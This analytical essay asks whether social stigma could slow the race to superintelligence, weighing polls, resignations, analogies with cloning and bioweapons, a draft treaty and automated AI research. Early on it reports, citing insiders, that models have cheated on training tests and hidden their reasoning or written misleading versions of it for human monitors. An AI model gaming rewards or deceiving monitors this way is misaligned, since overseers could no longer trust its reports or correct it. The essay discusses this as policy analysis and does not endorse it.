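Many Americans now disapprove of the pace of AI. In the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. A September Quinnipiac poll found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

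Neither question measured whether people would think less of a neighbour who worked on AI, or would refuse such a job themselves. People can want companies to slow down and still use their products every day. Altman reported in January 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users, up from about 100 million a little over a year earlier. TIME cites a July 2023 poll in which 62% of Americans were concerned about AI and 21% excited, but the pollsters asked a different question, so comparing it with the newer results doesn't show how fast opinion has changed.

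Opinion inside the companies is more relevant, because employees could refuse to do the work. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Models have learned to cheat on the tests that reward them in training, and the most advanced ones have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want companies to stop training new models.

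Mills doesn't report how many employees hold each view. The two dozen sources are a small fraction of the two companies' thousands of staff, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. The sources also seem more afraid of the models than ashamed of their jobs, much as the evidence on mirror life frightened Adamala and Glass. Several accused executives of being out of touch with the danger, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. This is moral criticism of their leaders, which is different from shunning them.

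The researcher Mills quotes on models that could trick people stayed anonymous. In 2006 Goertzel found that people hid their wish to build AGI. Now some people in the industry hide their doubts about it. Fear for their reputations could be one reason, but confidentiality agreements and fear of being fired would have the same effect.

### What people and companies have done

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training, the first large stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's delay changed its work, but neither company attributed its decision to public disapproval. A company has reason to be careful with models it can't control even if nobody disapproves of its work.

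Some employees want to keep the strongest models inside the companies. This would address the objection to releasing them, but it wouldn't stop anyone from pursuing superintelligence, and outsiders would see less of the work. The Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Leaders have also changed what they say in public. In early 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI was now aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Mills reports that in 2026 Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Evan Hubinger wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for Anthropic "to keep safe", citing an essay by his chief executive, Dario Amodei. So asking for a slowdown no longer marks someone as an outsider. But the companies give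 up little by making these statements unless the limits take effect.

A few people have resigned and explained why. Steven Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 and said that the pace of AI development terrified him. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with his accusation about gambling with lives. Resigning is better evidence of conviction than answering a pollster because it means giving up a job. But not everyone who leaves gives up the work. Jan Leike quit OpenAI in May 2024 over how it was pursuing the goal, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and that same month joined Anthropic, a rival pursuing the same goal.

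The people who protested outside Anthropic in November 2026 changed their own behaviour, but the evidence doesn't show that they changed anyone else's. Anthropic's shares began trading that day as planned.

Resignations also don't count the people who never apply, whom stigma should affect first. A computer science student who decides against a job at OpenAI and goes into medical software makes no public statement. No survey seems to have asked AI researchers or students how often they have refused work on superintelligence, or whether they did so because of danger, disgrace or lack of interest. The closest evidence points against a deterrent effect, since the field has kept growing even though the typical AI researcher in the surveys Grace cites saw some chance that AI would cause human extinction.

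### Superintelligence on the door

Since 2024, several AI companies have openly named the goal. They would avoid doing so if it had become disgraceful among the people they want to hire.

| Organization | Announced | How its leaders describe the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, a new company | June 2024 | "Safe" superintelligence |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | "Personal" superintelligence |
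| Microsoft's MAI Superintelligence Team | November 2025 | "Humanist" superintelligence |

Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students behind AlexNet, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Suleyman leads Microsoft's superintelligence team. Microsoft announced the team about two weeks after the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing the technology. Microsoft is a large, cautious company, and it evidently did not think the word "superintelligence" would drive away customers, recruits or shareholders.

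Money hasn't become scarce either. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within three months of its launch, before it had a product, whereas DeepMind began with £2 million. In June 2025 Altman said Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had a reason to make a rival look extravagant, but several researchers did leave OpenAI for Meta that summer.

High pay alone doesn't prove that stigma is weak, because employers sometimes pay more for work that people find distasteful. But top AI researchers are scarce and companies compete fiercely for them, which would explain the high pay without any stigma. If stigma were raising pay, companies should also struggle to fill jobs that other skilled people could do, and there is no sign of that.

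The descriptions in the table suggest that companies expect moral objections. Goertzel dropped "Real AI" to avoid offending other researchers. "Safe" and "humanist" are meant to reassure people who fear that superintelligence would harm them. So far, disapproval has had a clearer effect on how companies describe superintelligence than on whether they try to build it.

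## Do the lessons from biology hold for superintelligence?

Several AI companies have openly made superintelligence their goal, so disapproval hasn't yet affected them as it did the scientists who could have cloned a child. People who hope for the same effect on AI often point to biology. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on AI and legal personality, cites human cloning and biological and chemical weapons as proof that red lines can exist. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, list cloning, germline editing and biological weapons among the technologies that safety concerns, taboos or chance held back. They still guess a 70% chance that people won't deliberately stall AGI once they see it coming, because it could greatly benefit the economy and people's lives.

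### When restraint has worked

Sandberg, who attributed the lack of cloned people to low demand, thinks bans can also work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many parties share the decision. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but code is easy to copy and send abroad. Governments couldn't keep the principles of nuclear weapons secret either, but they could restrict access to the materials and key components.

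Drug bans illustrate Sandberg's point that bans affect research more than they affect the technology itself. Illegal production and use remained widespread for decades, but the bans drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs.

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed or gave up. He thinks three features helped: a long development path with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable along the way, a single institution that effectively owned the technology, and public aversion. One of his cases comes from AI. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a ten-year initiative to build "machines that think". Because it held the money, it could end the initiative on its own, and in the early 1990s it did so and moved the money to applied computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions.

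In 2022 Maas judged that all three features were absent or weaker in AI. Public aversion may now be stronger than he thought, since most Americans said in a 2026 AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast. The other two features are still missing.

These conditions are only a rough guide, because people disagree about why particular technologies were abandoned. Maas credits treaties with ending America's Vietnam-era weather-control programs, but Sandberg notes that the technique was limited and unreliable anyway.

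### Comparing the cases

| | Human cloning | Heritable gene editing | Gain-of-function research | Biological weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Very low | Some parents and investors | Some virologists and health agencies | A few governments | Companies, investors and governments |
| Profit along the way | Some, from pets and livestock | Little, except from treating patients' own cells | Almost none | None | Large |
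| Capable groups | A few laboratories | More than for cloning | Probably tens of institutions | A few states | About ten companies |
| Visibility | Easy to hide until a birth | Easy to hide until a birth | Grants and papers reveal much of it | Easy to hide | Data centres are conspicuous, ideas are not |
| State backing | None | None | American grants, until the 2025 suspension | Strong but secret | Rival governments want the advantage |
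| Substitutes | Reprogrammed cells, for research | Choosing a healthy embryo, for most couples | Safer experiments, of disputed value | Nuclear weapons, for some states | Narrow AI tools, for some purposes |
| Forbidden line | Clear | Clear | Blurred | Depends on purpose | Blurred |
| Who holds the purse | Private backers | Private investors | Mostly governments | Governments | Companies and their investors |

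Few groups are capable of pursuing superintelligence, as with cloning. But it also attracts governments, as biological weapons did, and the line between acceptable and forbidden work is as blurred as it is in gain-of-function research. The biggest difference is that steps toward superintelligence can earn far more money than steps toward the forbidden goal did in any of the four biological fields.

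### Money at every step

Hardly anyone wanted a cloned child, but hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. Most of them presumably want a better assistant rather than superintelligence, and in the Future of Life Institute's poll most Americans wanted companies to wait before building it. But the improvements that make a better assistant also help companies build superintelligence, so customers pay for progress toward a goal they may oppose.

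An AI model that falls far short of superintelligence can still write code and answer questions for paying customers, whereas an edited embryo has no buyer until somebody is willing to turn it into a child. In 2010 DeepMind had to find investors who shared its unfashionable belief in AGI, but a company with a successful product needs much less faith and approval from outsiders. Sandberg thinks AI's "immense desirability" makes it more plausible that people will find ways to make it safe than that they will give it up.

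Governments also have less control over funding for AI. The NIH could suspend pathogen research in 2025 because it was funding that research, but no agency has the same power over AI companies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, lists private industry's dominance of AI as one of the main differences, since states controlled nuclear technology from the start.

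Disapproval would therefore have to reach investors, customers and suppliers. Anthropic's stock market listing may help campaigners a little, because they can now press pension funds and other large shareholders to sell.

### A goal without a clear boundary

Developers approach superintelligence through the same work that improves ordinary products, so colleagues often can't tell whom to blame, and even the developers can't say exactly when they would cross the line. *From Slaves to Synths?* points out that the law can't easily define how closely a computer must resemble a human mind before a prohibition applies. Gain-of-function rules had a similar weakness because they depended on forecasting what an altered virus would do.

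The word "superintelligence" has also become vaguer recently. President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has started calling the whole technology "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the new name in September. But in the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese version called it an AI dialogue.

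If Trump's usage spreads, a campaign against "superintelligence" will sound like a campaign against translation software. Companies could dismiss the campaign as absurd, or the public could come to dislike all AI equally. Tuberculosis researchers lost their funding in 2025 because of a similarly broad label.

### Rivalry between governments

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers a voluntary moratorium that would begin immediately or when AI systems showed hazardous abilities such as hacking. It calls mutual restraint implausible because militaries want those abilities. The Soviet biological weapons program supports this pessimism. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is more encouraging, but the United States already had nuclear weapons that could destroy the same cities, whereas no government has a weapon that would make superintelligence redundant.

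The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss the dangers of AI. Fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for their September 2026 summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Besides the dialogue on risks and benefits, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work, and that Washington was strengthening its ban on Chinese companies at the same time.

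None of these measures limits how powerful a system either country may build. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) said that the two countries share the risk but that competition looms.

The incident channel could still affect stigma indirectly. AI researchers who believe that a rival country is secretly racing ahead will have the same excuse as the Soviet weapons scientists who thought the Americans were cheating. If governments can ask each other about suspicious events, they are more likely to correct such a belief, though they can lie to each other.

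### Few builders and scarce talent

The strongest points in favour of stigma are that few groups could build superintelligence and that those groups depend on a small number of people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) name eight leading developers, all American or Chinese, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. They say a few other companies may also have enough talent.

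Few laboratories could have cloned a child either, but most biologists who avoided human cloning had never started. The leading AI companies are already working toward superintelligence, so stigma would have to make people quit, which is harder than making them choose something else.

A stigma against pursuing superintelligence would also have to work in more than one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing to stop others, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

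By one estimate, the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are commonly believed to be critical. In 2025 David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant computing budget to develop a leading model. A few dozen of those people could cause real delays by refusing to do the work. These researchers also know what they are working on. The Soviet government could hide the purpose of its program from most of its employees, but a company that advertises superintelligence can't easily do that.

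On the other hand, scarcity protects these researchers from the usual consequences of disgrace, because a rival will hire them if their employer fires them. Companies may also need fewer people than they have. Google listed 1,135 contributors to its Gemini 1.5 model, while the Chinese company DeepSeek listed 199 for its V3 model, though the two companies may have counted differently. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so replacements exist, even if few have the experience Luan had in mind.

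### Conspicuous buildings, portable ideas

AI's hardware meets Sandberg's condition of large and visible infrastructure. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 top-end chips are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. Finding those with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. Chip production is also easy to watch, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

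Someone looking at a data centre from outside can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the infrastructure for dangerous AI work has many other uses, and predicts that this will require more monitoring than other technologies have needed. Being able to see data centres therefore helps inspectors with a right of entry more than it helps colleagues who want to know whom to shun.

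AI meets one of Sandberg's conditions for success because of its hardware. It also meets one of his conditions for failure, because its algorithms are as portable as the encryption code that American export controls failed to contain.

### A danger to the builders themselves

Cloning a child would mainly endanger the child and the surrogate mother, but losing control of a superintelligence could kill everyone, including the person who lost control of it. Mirror life poses a similar danger, which frightened Adamala and Glass into stopping without pressure from colleagues.

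Many AI researchers recognize the danger. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Company leaders have said similar things. In 2015, the year OpenAI began, Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

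Fear alone hasn't stopped the race to build superintelligence. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him. The mirror life researchers could expect that if they stopped, nobody else would finish the work soon, but an AI executive who stops expects a competitor to continue, so he gives up the profit and still faces most of the danger. Stigma would at least give him a personal reason to stop that doesn't depend on what his competitors do.

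### Could narrow AI be the substitute?

Reprogrammed stem cells removed the main respectable reason for cloning human embryos, and Aguirre hopes that "Tool AI" could do the same for superintelligence. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he defines Tool AI as AI that people can control, and wants to exclude systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. He would accept a powerful system for predicting the effects of drugs, or a general one that answers questions but doesn't act on its own.

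He thinks people would lose surprisingly little. Some of the most capable systems, such as those that recognize speech or make scientific predictions, are already narrow. Doctors and physicists could use them to speed up their work, though he concedes that curing every disease would take longer. If superintelligence has some unique benefit, humanity can still get it later, once someone knows how to build it safely.

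This is a good argument to put to a scientist who wants to cure cancer. It also gives AI researchers a respectable alternative, much as chemists can still make mirror molecules for medicine. But the substitute for cloned embryos succeeded because it was simpler and served the same purpose. Many companies want AI that can take over whole jobs, which requires autonomy and generality together. A system that only answers questions won't satisfy a customer who wants an agent to run a software project for a week.

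Sandberg raises the related problem that limiting what AI systems can do works in some applications but rules out many of the most valuable ones. He mentions self-driving cars and open-ended question answering, though Aguirre's definition could allow both. Tool AI also isn't a separate path, because a company could build an excellent general question-answerer within Aguirre's limits and then need only to add autonomy to cross them. Yamanaka's reprogrammed cells, by contrast, didn't bring anyone that close to a cloned baby.

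Governments want something different again. Aguirre argues that a race between the United States and China only determines "which nation superintelligence gets first", and he proposes a national project on secure, trustworthy AI instead. A government that accepts his view of the danger has no reason to race, but one that thinks it can control a superintelligence won't consider secure software as valuable.

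### A draft treaty that restricts research

Scher and colleagues don't expect substitutes to be enough. Under the treaty they propose, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 computing operations and monitor training that uses more than 10^22. It would also put any cluster of more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, under supervision.

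Limiting chips isn't enough because algorithms improve. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. Sixteen chips would take about two years to train a model that needs 10^24 operations. After four more years of progress at that rate, a model of the same ability would need 81 times less computation, and the same chips could train it in about nine days.

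The treaty would therefore directly restrict some research, including research on better training methods for general AI, ways of training outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

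Scher and colleagues think that pushing dangerous research "outside of accepted social norms" would have a real effect. They suggest that governments start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. A law could also draw the clear boundary that stigma now lacks. An international office would classify research as controlled or prohibited and answer questions from scientists who weren't sure, so colleagues would know what counted as a violation.

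But the office would have to keep revising its categories. American officials used five definitions of risky virus research between 2013 and 2026, and the confusion remained. Exceptions for particular uses would also be hard to police, because a team that finds a cheaper way to train a system to read X-rays may have found a cheaper way to train general models.

To catch violations of the treaty, inspectors would interview researchers, follow their careers and place auditors in some organizations, and whistleblowers could receive asylum. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has no inspectors. Scher and colleagues think determined intelligence agencies would notice a large secret project, but they admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape detection. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, that governments could abuse the monitoring, and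 that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

If some work did go underground, secrecy might slow it less than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it slowed biological weapons programs. AI companies already hide their methods from competitors and still make fast progress, and a team can make exact copies of software but not of living organisms. But if Luan is right about how few people can lead such work, a hidden project would struggle to recruit them.

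### When AI systems do the research

Stigma acts on people, and companies are trying to do research with fewer of them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). The company hopes to have a full "automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (Chen, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026).

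This weakens the effect of disapproval on a laboratory. Stigma probably deters beginners most, and a research intern does beginners' work. If half of a company's researchers left in disgust, AI that doubled the output of the rest could make up for the loss. The company would also have fewer employees who might object or, like Coxon, resign and tell the public why.

For now, automation also makes the remaining people more important, because they still have to choose the problems, judge the results and decide how to use the chips. When fewer people do this work, each person who refuses sets the company back more, and campaigners have fewer people to persuade. The campaigners' advantage will shrink as the systems need less direction.

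Automated research would undermine the draft treaty too. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can do a substantial share of AI research, because after that, limits on training new models wouldn't be enough. Governments would also have to control what existing models do, which would require more invasive monitoring. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the models of that August didn't obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much. OpenAI announced its intern ten months after they published the treaty.

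If OpenAI meets its 2028 target, campaigners have about fifteen months to change researchers' minds while the company still depends heavily on them. OpenAI might miss that target, but it met the one it set in October 2025 for the intern. A taboo can form that fast, since much of the world condemned human cloning within weeks of the news about Dolly in 1997, though nobody's salary depended on cloning people then.
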